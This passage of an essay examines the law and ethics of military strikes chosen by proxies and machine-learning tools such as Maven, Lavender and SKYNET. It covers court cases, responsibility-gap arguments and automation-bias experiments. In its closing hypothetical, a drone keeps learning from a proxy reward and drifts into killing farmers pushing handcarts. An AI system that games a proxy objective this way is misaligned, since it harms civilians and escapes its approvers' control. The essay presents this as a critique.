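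The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The review was still unpublished when Bloomberg described it in September, but Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States had hit the school.

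### Evidence that could settle the cause

The military should be able to establish most of the facts still in dispute, because databases and planning software usually log what users saw and did.

| What the logs might show | Where the main failure would lie |
|---|---|
| The analyst's note never reached the DIA, and officers saw no warning about the record's age | Data |
| Maven recommended the building and displayed the military label without its date | Software |
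| Officers saw a warning and dismissed it on their own initiative | The officers' judgement |
| Commanders told officers to skip re-verification, or left too few people to do it | Command |

More than one of these could be true. It would help most to know what officers did with similar warnings about other targets that day. If they checked most of the old records and missed this one, the strike looks like an individual mistake. If they dismissed hundreds of warnings, somebody had probably decided not to delay the opening attack for the checks, and other out-of-date entries may have led to strikes as well.

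Investigators could also establish whether the school building was on Central Command's list before anyone used Maven to plan the attack. If it was, officers might have bombed it without the software, though perhaps more slowly. If Maven added it, investigators would need to find out whether the software had copied the DIA's label or classified the building from the images.

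## When acting on a proxy is a legal wrong, and what courts have said

Even with complete logs from Minab, lawyers would still argue about whether the strike was unlawful, whether anyone who took part committed a crime, and whether the families can bring a claim in court. These are separate questions, because an army can break the law of war without any of its members committing a crime, and the victims of a crime may find no court willing to hear them.

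### Honest mistakes and failures to check

Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians "the object of attack". On the prevailing view, an attacker who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter does not breach this rule. An honest but unreasonable belief does not meet this standard, for example if a pilot bombs a wedding in Yemen because they believe that every large gathering there is an al-Qaeda meeting.

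Some lawyers argue instead that aiming at a civilian always breaches the rule, and that a reasonable mistake only excuses the person who made it. Their view would give the family of a man killed by mistake a claim against the state. But it is hard to reconcile with article 57, which requires attackers to do only what is feasible to verify a target. It would be odd if a commander who did all of that still broke the law. The drawback of the prevailing view is that a family may lose someone to a reasonable mistake and have no legal wrong to complain of.

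Failing to verify a target can itself break the law. If a crew could have found out who was in a truck by radioing an allied patrol but fired without calling, it has broken the law even if the passengers turn out to be fighters.

In June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, killing 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren. In 2004, after the war, an arbitration commission held Eritrea liable for failing in its duty to take all feasible precautions, although it was not convinced that Eritrea had deliberately targeted a civilian neighbourhood.

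Careless planning can make a killing unlawful even when the person who fired acted on a reasonable belief. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. British soldiers shot them after officials said the three had planted a car bomb and could detonate it at the press of a button. The three were unarmed and had no detonator, and the car contained no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers had good reason for their belief, but held by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

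That was a human rights case, but fault can be divided the same way in war, because the person who fires seldom chose the targeting criterion. An officer who trusted the military label on the Minab school may have acted reasonably, while people who dismissed warnings about the label's age did not.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A criminal court has to establish what a particular person intended and knew. Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. Article 30 generally requires "intent and knowledge". A person knows a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". International Criminal Court judges have read that last phrase as requiring virtual certainty, so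 recklessness is not enough.

Under article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required mental element. The article does not say that the mistake must be reasonable. An officer who sincerely but unreasonably takes a jirga for a militant meeting may therefore have attacked unlawfully without committing this crime. However, the more unreasonable the belief, the more judges may doubt that the officer really held it.

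Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach, and so a war crime, to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. In 2003 the trial judges held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. A person is reckless if they accept the possibility of a result without being certain of it.

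The judges added that prosecutors must show the attacker was aware, or should have been aware, that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, which the judges had just excluded, but they narrowed it for doubtful cases by requiring prosecutors to show that no reasonable person could have believed the target was a combatant. The table applies both standards to an officer who ordered the strike on the six tribal guards in the opening example.

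| The officer's state of mind | Rome Statute | *Galić* |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the men were civilians | Crime | Crime |
| Thought they might well be civilians and did not care | Probably no crime | Crime, if no reasonable person could have thought them fighters |
| Carelessly assumed they were fighters | No crime | Probably no crime |
| Had good grounds to think they were fighters | No crime | No crime |

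The UN mission's finding about Minab, which rested on recklessness, belongs in the second row.

### The hospital at Kunduz

An American AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. The hospital belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US military four days earlier.

Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The intended target was a compound about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had seized from the Afghan intelligence service. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites in the aircraft's systems. After a missile threat forced the aircraft away from its planned orbit, its sensors became less accurate. When the crew entered the compound's coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. The crew then looked for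 a nearby building that matched a description from Afghan forces, and found the hospital.

The description was a proxy for the compound, and the hospital fitted it. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the coordinates correctly pointed to the compound, but the crew trusted the description instead. They saw nobody at the hospital commit a hostile act. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched a site on the list of protected sites.

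Central Command concluded that some personnel had violated both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel, who then led the command, said the violations did not amount to a war crime because the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. Sixteen service members, one of them a general, received administrative punishments such as reprimands or removal from command, but none faced a criminal trial. MSF objected that an army should not escape responsibility merely by ruling out intent, and called for an independent investigation.

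Votel's reasoning fits the Rome Statute better than it fits *Galić*. The crew believed they were attacking the Taliban, which would probably defeat a charge of intentionally attacking a hospital. A prosecutor relying on recklessness could have argued that the crew had two conflicting indications of the target's location and fired without resolving them. Even so, the American response was more severe than after the Kabul strike, for which the military punished nobody.

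German authorities reached a similar result over a different attack near the same city. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein called in an airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked, and it killed many civilians who had gathered around them. An informant had repeatedly said that only insurgents were there. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation because they concluded that Klein had believed only insurgents were present. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *Not prosecuting a Colonel and a Master Sergeant of the Bundeswehr* (2015), held that closing the investigation raised no constitutional concerns.

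### Ten civilians on a list of a hundred

In these cases the attackers did not know they were about to kill civilians. Measuring a targeting system's errors can remove that defence. Suppose a commander has a list of 100 people and knows from a reliable check that ten of them are civilians, but not which ten. (An officer relying on Lavender's 90% figure would be in roughly this position if the check had measured membership of the armed wings.) The commander attacks each person separately, when nobody else is nearby.

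On the commander's evidence, each person on the list has a 90% chance of being a fighter. A drone crew that confident about a single target might well meet the reasonable commander standard. If 100 officers each attacked one person on the same evidence, the same ten civilians would die, and it would be hard to say which officers had acted unlawfully. It is not obvious why the attacks should become unlawful because one officer ordered all of them.

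The counterargument is that the commander knows before the first launch that striking everyone on the list will kill ten civilians. Article 30 treats people as intending a consequence that they know will occur, so the commander would count as intending those deaths. This holds even if the commander doesn't know the exact number. If each of the 100 people on the list independently had a 10% chance of being a civilian, the chance that all were fighters would be about 1 in 38,000.

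The commander might reply that knowing some people on a list are civilians is different from knowing that a particular person is one. The Rome Statute requires an intention to make civilians the object of attack, and the commander would remove the ten civilians from the list if anyone could identify them.

The commander also cannot easily describe the ten deaths as incidental, because each civilian, like the tribal guards, would be the object of an attack. Someone defending the commander could argue that the whole campaign is a single attack, since many states assess military advantage across an operation rather than missile by missile. But that argument would let an army count any misidentification as incidental harm by grouping it with enough successful strikes.

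The verdict could therefore depend on whether the judges considered each missile separately or the target list as a whole. If they considered each missile separately, they would probably acquit under either standard, because a reasonable person could have believed that each target was a fighter. If they considered the whole list, they could find that the commander acted with knowledge, not just recklessly. No international court has decided such a case.

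The duty to verify is easier to apply when a better check is available. Suppose an hour's work on each of the 100 people on the list would expose six of the ten civilians, but the delay would allow three of the fighters to escape. A commander who skips the check saves 100 hours and catches those three fighters, but kills six civilians the check would have identified. If an army uses the list over several weeks, it would be hard to argue that 100 hours of checking was infeasible. If no check could distinguish the ten civilians from the fighters, the remaining question is whether a 10% chance of error is too high, and the treaties give no figure.

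### Statistical evidence about individuals

Philosophers of law have long debated whether a high probability alone justifies acting against a particular person. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of a ticket, with no other evidence. There is a 50.1% chance that the spectator is a gatecrasher, which seems to meet the civil standard of proof, since a claim need only be more likely true than false. Most people nonetheless think the organiser should lose. Otherwise the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

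The commander's list has the same structure, though each judgment on it is more likely to be right. Each case looks strong enough by itself, but acting on all of them guarantees a known number of wrongs.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence must have an appropriate causal connection with the fact in dispute, which the organiser's evidence lacks. If a witness saw the spectator climb the fence, the climbing explains her testimony, but the spectator's conduct does not explain the other 500 unpaid seats.

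Some targeting evidence is like the unpaid seats. If 90% of the men in a district are fighters, that doesn't show what any particular man has done. Video of him laying a bomb is individual evidence in Thomson's sense. Phone-based scores are harder to classify. Zaidan's high SKYNET score came from his own journeys, which he made for his work as a journalist. The records were about him, but the inference that he was linked to al-Qaeda depended on what other people with similar records had done.

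War differs from a lawsuit in ways that can justify acting on weaker evidence than a criminal court would demand. If a court rejects the organiser's claim, he loses the price of a ticket, but a fighter whom an army leaves alone may kill people. An army is also usually trying to prevent what someone will do, while a court looks back at what someone did. The distinction still matters, because a mistaken strike kills someone, whereas a mistaken judgment over a ticket can be reversed.

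A harder objection is that human identification also has an error rate, but nobody has measured it. The team in Kabul watched Zemari Ahmadi himself for eight hours and was wrong about him. Khan and Gopal's survey in northern Iraq found no discernible Islamic State target near roughly one strike in ten. A commander who relies on human analysts may therefore be killing as many civilians as the commander with the list, without knowing it. If individual evidence is right 80% of the time and a statistical score is right 90% of the time, relying on individual evidence kills twice as many civilians per 100 targets.

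This objection holds against condemning the list only because its error rate is known, since punishing commanders for measuring their mistakes would encourage them to stop measuring. But it does not justify a 10% error rate, because two methods can both be too unreliable to kill with. A better rule would treat measuring error rates as part of the duty to verify targets. An army that could feasibly find out how often its method picks civilians, but chooses not to, has not done everything feasible to check its targets.

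### Zaidan, Kareem and the kill list

Someone who fears being on such a list might sue before an attack. In March 2017, Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom the NSA's model had scored highly, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who reported on rebels in Syria, sued the US government. They asked a federal court in Washington to rule that their inclusion on a "Kill List" was unlawful, and to stop the government from including them without giving them a chance to object.

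In June 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claims because he lacked standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The judge rejected the government's argument that he could not rely on the leaked SKYNET slides, and she assumed that his name was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists. But she found it speculative to conclude that he was also on a kill list. He had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. Zaidan did not appeal.

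Kareem alleged more supporting facts. He said that five airstrikes had narrowly missed him between June and August 2016, that two of them hit his news organisation's office, and that another destroyed one of its vehicles while he sat in a vehicle nearby. The judge found it plausible that he was a target and allowed his constitutional claims to proceed, including the claim that he was entitled to notice and a hearing.

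Kareem wanted to know whether the United States had targeted him and, if so, why. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In September 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia opened its opinion in *Kareem v. Haspel* by asking what constitutional right could be more essential than due process before the government takes a life. It then dismissed the case because it saw no way to litigate the claims without risking the disclosure of secrets.

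The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on a different ground. *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) held that Kareem had never had standing, because he had not plausibly alleged either that the United States launched any of the five strikes or that any of them was aimed at him. Several air forces were bombing those parts of Syria, and the court thought pro-government forces were more likely to have carried out the strikes. Kareem said that one missile was an American-type Hellfire, but his lawyer conceded that he could not be certain. The Supreme Court declined to review the case without giving a reason, according to a news report reproduced in Reprieve's *Stop Unlawful Drone Strikes*.

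The appeals court reasoned sensibly that in a city under heavy bombardment, several near misses are weak evidence that a particular government is targeting a particular man. It warned that otherwise anybody with an electronic device, some contact with militants and explosions nearby could bring such a suit. An intelligence agency may also use phone data and contact with militants to put a person under suspicion, though it can collect more of both and combine them with other evidence. The person cannot find out what the agency has, and without standing cannot get a court order to see it.

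### One Yemeni strike in two countries' courts

Families of people who have already died do not have to show that an attack is imminent, but they face other obstacles. On 29 August 2012, four missiles killed five men in the Yemeni village of Khashamir. One of the men was Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda a few days earlier. Three strangers had come to meet him, and he had asked Waleed bin Ali Jaber, a local policeman, to go with him.

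The relatives of Salem and Waleed sued the United States. They alleged that this was a signature strike on the three strangers and that Salem and Waleed were collateral damage. They argued that there was no evidence the strangers were lawful targets, and that the drone's operators could have attacked earlier, when the strangers were alone in the countryside, or asked Yemeni forces to arrest them at a checkpoint. A Yemeni security official had offered the family $100,000 in US currency. He first said the money came from the US government, but withdrew the statement when a relative asked for it in writing.

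In *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), the D.C. Circuit accepted these allegations as true for the purpose of its decision but dismissed the case under the political question doctrine, by which judges leave some decisions to the president and Congress. The court followed a 2010 ruling in which the full D.C. Circuit rejected a claim by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory destroyed by American missiles. The owners said they made medicine, not chemical weapons. In both cases, the judges said they could decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether a particular attack was mistaken or unjustified. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Jaber case in November 2017, according to the American Society of International Law.

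The court's decision to treat the status of the three strangers as a matter of policy is harder to understand than judges' reluctance to second-guess the timing of an attack, because American courts do examine whether prisoners at Guantánamo Bay belonged to enemy forces. The court explained that the Constitution gives judges a role in reviewing detention but no comparable role in reviewing missile strikes. As a result, the family of a man killed in a US strike cannot dispute in court that he was an enemy fighter, as he could have done himself if the United States had captured him.

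Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one criticising the doctrine she had just applied. She thought the doctrine sensible for a president's response to a single threat, but "wholly inadequate" for a standard procedure that officials will repeat hundreds or thousands of times. Her distinction resembles the one between a single strike and the list of 100 people. A court may be unable to judge an isolated decision because it depends too much on its circumstances, but somebody could review the criteria and results of a repeated method. She called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?"

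Members of the same family also sued Germany. Data for American drones over Yemen passes through a satellite relay station at Ramstein, a US air base in south-western Germany. The US military told the German defence ministry about the station in 2010 and 2011, and Germany raised no objection (Frau and Brunner, *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, 2026). The family argued that Germany therefore had to protect their right to life.

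A court in Cologne rejected the claim in 2015, but an appeal court in Münster partly accepted it in 2019. According to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use its air base* (2021), a report by a University of Bonn project on international law, the Münster judges found important "factual indications" that past American strikes involving Ramstein had broken international law. They ordered the government to take steps to ensure the base was used lawfully. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that ruling in 2020.

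On 15 July 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against the family, but it accepted more of their argument than any American court had. It held that Germany has a general responsibility to uphold human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even for foreigners abroad. This responsibility becomes an enforceable duty to protect if there is a sufficient connection with German state authority and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life. Frau and Brunner read the judgment as finding that the relay station provided the connection. The complaint failed because the court did not find the required danger of systematic violations.

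Unlike the American judges, the German court examined the criteria for choosing targets. Courthouse News reported that the court found the evidence did not show that the United States used unacceptable criteria to identify military targets in Yemen. The court considered the American interpretation of the law defensible, though it differs from Germany's in places. It also gave considerable weight to the German government's legal opinion, which judges may set aside only if it is indefensible, not merely because they think it wrong.

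According to Ermert's *Ramstein landmark ruling*, the court said that even a high number of civilian casualties could not by itself establish a serious danger of systematic violations. The court was right as a matter of law, because a casualty total, such as Gaza's, reveals little about how often an army mistakes civilians for fighters. An error rate for the criteria would be much better evidence, but a state that keeps its criteria secret is unlikely to publish one and may never have measured it.

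*No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), a statement by ECCHR, the human rights organisation that supported the family, said the court had failed to send a strong signal. ECCHR lawyer Andreas Schüller nevertheless welcomed the finding that German courts can review such violations in future cases.

An early attempt to use the ruling failed in February 2026, when the court refused to hear a Palestinian man's complaint about German exports of tank parts to Israel, finding that he had not sufficiently substantiated it. The court left open whether Germany owed him a duty of protection. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Illusion of Compliance* (2026) objects that he could hardly have provided more evidence without confidential information from the Israeli military.

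## Who answers when the proxy was optimised

When a court declines to hear a family's claim, it does not decide who was at fault. If a machine-learning model helped choose the target, some philosophers' arguments imply that nobody was at fault.

Suppose an army trains a model on the phone records of 200 known couriers. Their phones often spend a single night in a remote village and receive short calls from many numbers. The phone of a vet who treats goats in those villages shows the same pattern. The model gives her a high score, and the army kills her in a drone strike. Nobody at headquarters had heard of her or had written down "single nights in remote villages" as a reason to attack anyone.

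Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can break the usual connection between a harm and the people behind the machine. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Neither was writing about signature strikes, but their reasoning extends to the vet's death:

1. A person is responsible for a death only if they controlled what caused it and could foresee it.
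2. Nobody chose or foresaw the signature that picked out the vet.
3. So nobody is responsible for her death.

Sparrow also holds that war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, and that fighting on any other terms treats the enemy "like vermin". He therefore thinks it wrong to use a weapon that typically kills people without anyone being responsible, though he allows for the occasional blameless accident.

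### What people chose

The second premise is partly true. Matthias explains that older "symbolic" AI programs hold their knowledge as explicit rules that an engineer can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, and its makers can only give it test cases and see how it responds. An analyst who writes "armed men in trucks" on a list can defend or withdraw that item, which nobody can do for a pattern that nobody has read.

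But people made many other decisions before the model scored the vet.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | How it could have led to the vet's death |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Policymaker and designer | "Courier" covered anyone who had ever carried a message for a militant |
| The training examples | Designer | They included no known vets, traders or nurses, so the model could not learn how they differ from couriers |
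| The threshold | Analyst, under pressure from the commander | The analyst lowered it to produce more targets |
| The accuracy check | Designer and analyst | It measured overall accuracy, not how many flagged people were civilians |
| The rule on when to act | Commander and policymaker | It allowed a strike on the score alone |

A different decision in any row might have saved her. People made the same kinds of decisions in the real cases. For example, NSA analysts picked SKYNET's training phones, and Israeli officers said the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking them.

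These systems also differ from the weapon in Sparrow's main example, a robot that bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, such as revenge for other robots. The courier model has no reasons or aims. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always transfer to another, as in this case.

People can foresee what kind of person will be harmed without knowing who it will be. A council that takes down the crash barrier on a mountain road does not know who will drive off the edge, but it is still to blame when somebody does. Anyone who knows that a courier model will flag people who travel for innocent reasons can foresee that it will flag someone like the vet. An army that has measured the model's error rate can even estimate how many such people it will kill.

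A learned signature can deprive a family of an explanation even when there is somebody to blame. Sparrow thinks a victim's relatives should learn both who is responsible and what their reasons were. The army could tell the vet's family that it attacked everyone with a score above 80, and the people who adopted that rule can answer for it, but they may not know why she scored 85.

### Answering for a risk

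The first premise requires control over whatever caused the death, but people often blame someone who controlled only whether to take a risk. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on teams of soldiers and AI systems, counts recklessness and negligence as grounds for blame, though neither requires an intention to harm. A person can be negligent without foreseeing the harm, if it was probable and they failed to consider it.

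Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use negligence to reject Sparrow's responsibility gap. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes, even though the learner was steering. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller reply that when children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, responsibility clearly lies with its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him abduct and arm the children.

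One of Matthias's examples supports this. Engineers designed a system to diagnose lung cancer from microscope images in places without a specialist. They made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, because users knew of this limitation in advance and it was the less dangerous way to err. That is plausible for a clinic, where a false alarm can lead to a second test, but in targeting a false alarm can kill. By the same reasoning, an army's choice of the more dangerous error should count against it.

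Matthias adds that society as a whole decides to use such a system because its benefits outweigh its risks. This excuse is weaker in war, because the vet and her neighbours had no say in whether a foreign army used the courier model and may have gained nothing from it.

Taking a known risk is not always wrong, though. Simpson and Müller compare weapons with bridges, which must meet a required degree of reliability, or "tolerance level". The engineer must build to that level, drivers must respect the posted limits, and a public authority must set the standard and inspect the work. A driver who takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons is at fault. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the fault lies with the builder and probably the inspector too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because building it to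 withstand such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller accept that weapons could cause deaths of this kind. If a robot that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants were morally permissible, nobody would be to blame for that one death. Their two conditions are that civilians must face less risk from the robots than from an all-human army, and that the risk must be as low as technology allows.

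A lower error rate is not enough to show that a system meets these conditions. Suppose human analysts find 50 targets a year and are wrong about ten of them, while a model finds 1,000 and is wrong about 100. The model has half the analysts' error rate but leads to ten times as many civilian deaths. By Simpson and Müller's test, the risk to civilians has risen, so the army could not excuse those deaths as permissible malfunctions.

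### When everyone met the standard

The people involved in the vet's death might each have a defence. The developer delivered a model that met the specification. The analyst followed the procedure, the commander relied on a tool that others had validated, and the policymaker approved the programme without seeing which features the model used.

Suppose the specification required 99% overall accuracy, which a model can reach even if nearly everyone it flags is innocent. The developer can reasonably defend itself by saying that the model met the specification, unless it knew the criteria were poor and kept quiet. Whoever wrote the specification cannot use that defence, because they chose the measure.

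Matthias holds that when an ordinary machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what happens. Here the operator is the army. Simpson and Müller think that if engineers build to a legal standard and have a good excuse for not knowing that it is too lax, moral responsibility for the harm is public. In both accounts, a developer who shows that the model met its specification is cleared, and the state must answer for the standard it accepted.

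The analyst and the commander have a stronger defence if they could not have known that the validation was inadequate, and a weaker one if the list kept growing under pressure for targets and they did not ask why. The policymaker could have asked, without understanding the features, how many civilians a typical list was likely to include and what evidence a strike required besides a score. Devitt excuses people who were badly informed unless their own actions kept them uninformed, so a minister who arranges not to be told the error rate is still to blame.

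The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. In Devitt's summary, it is one of four barriers to accountability that computers create, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. When many people are involved, a responsible person can be hard to find, but an investigator with the contracts, emails and system logs might still find them, as the Pentagon might for Minab. In a true responsibility gap, even an investigator with a complete record would find nobody who had done wrong.

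Some cases lie between these two. If five people were each slightly careless, together they might make the vet's death likely even though none of them deserved severe punishment. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt draws on, uses "systemic collateral damage" for civilian deaths that result from an institution's rules, procedures and training. She argues that armed forces wrongly treat such deaths as accidents, and that they should bear moral responsibility as organisations. Critics object that an organisation cannot feel guilt, but it can still pay compensation, change a threshold and dismiss the people who set it.

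Radeljić (2026) argues in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* that states benefit from this spread of responsibility, because they can evade blame when designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders each own part of a decision. This could happen whether or not anyone planned it, so it is not evidence of a deliberate scheme.

An obvious remedy is to name someone responsible beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish commanders for actions they could not control. The proposal partly answers this objection, because the person has agreed to take the blame. It would also give that person a strong reason to ask about error rates before agreeing. But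 the promise means little without consequences. General McKenzie called himself "fully responsible" for the Kabul strike, and the military punished nobody.

### Human approval and the moral crumple zone

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every attack would for a time avoid the problem of who is responsible, but not when that person depends on a machine for the facts. If software identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile, and the fighter pilot has no other way of knowing, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame for shooting down what turns out to be an airliner.

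The pilot may get the blame anyway. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Devitt illustrates this with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving test car hit in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software kept changing its classification of her. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, switched to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and alerted the operator, who had been using a phone, with 0.2 seconds left.

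Uber had made the car's safety settings less sensitive because staff found them distracting. A year before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

Devitt distinguishes "bad apples", who mean to do harm, from "cooked apples", whose organisations put them in conditions where they are likely to fail. People who monitor a system that rarely goes wrong tend to lose concentration, as British naval radar operators did during long watches. The Uber operator was partly to blame, because watching the road was the job, but that does not excuse the company, which had removed the colleague who might have kept the operator alert.

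Devitt also sees the punishments after the attack on the Kunduz hospital as an example of a moral crumple zone. The comparison is less convincing, because one of the people punished was a general and the crew had disregarded coordinates for the correct building. Still, Devitt has a point that nobody higher up answered for the systems involved, even though the aircraft had taken off without its list of protected sites.

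Devitt holds that people deserve blame for a decision only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to choose. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking from the voice that a target on Lavender's list is male understands little about the target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. In either account, the reviewer is not the person most at fault, because someone else set the time limit or the acceptable level of confidence.

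Devitt proposes interviewing operators about where in the process they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement and able to decide. Their answers would not settle who was actually responsible. But if most reviewers in a trial said they felt unable to reject a target, an army would learn before the first strike that human review was not working as a safeguard.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's identification

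Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to this kind of advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten trials with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

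Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by about 1.7 percentage points. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse.

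Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors in the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
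| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into an error, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason. The study cannot establish this because the estimates in the second row adjust for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for nationality or the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became common.

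The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as aversion to algorithms. That interpretation is doubtful because the AI's advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so participants would have had to reject roughly 90% of the correct advice. Since the cadets averaged 77% in practice, many had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

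The last two rows of the table matter most for assigning blame. Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when they believed the adviser had passed extensive tests. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so this belief was no guide to whether the advice was right, though relying on such a description would be sensible if it were true. If trained officers rely on a tool's reputation for passing tests, much of the responsibility for their mistakes belongs to whoever certified it.

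Human approval will probably work less well in real targeting than in these experiments. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and in the easier trials they could check it. An officer reviewing a target list sees the machine's answer first and may have no other evidence. The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. But no lives were at stake in the experiments, and real officers may take more care.

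People do not simply obey machines, either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Contextual information that the AI lacked did help. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight but also made less effort when the AI was confident.

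Both results weaken the case for relying on human approval. A reviewer who checks the highest scores less carefully would probably miss the vet, even if that reviewer often disagreed with the machine on other cases. A list of the vets working in the district would probably help more than a rule requiring someone to sign off.

Experts disagree about how the crew of the USS Vincennes erred. Crootof thinks the crew deferred to the ship's computer, while Kahn and colleagues say the computer correctly identified the Iranian airliner and the crew rejected that identification.

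Sometimes the organisation decides how far its staff should trust the machine. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to errors in automated identification and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues accept that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior decision-makers rather than the operator's bias.

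### A weapon that revises its own signature

So far, people have set the signature before using it. In a hypothetical alternative, engineers train a drone to hunt mortar teams along a front line by recognising small groups carrying long tubes. Officers test it, and a general approves its use. The drone then keeps learning, and counts a strike as a success if mortar fire from the area decreases. Fighters start hiding their mortars in handcarts. Within a month the drone is attacking people who push handcarts at dawn, and it kills two farmers taking water to their fields.

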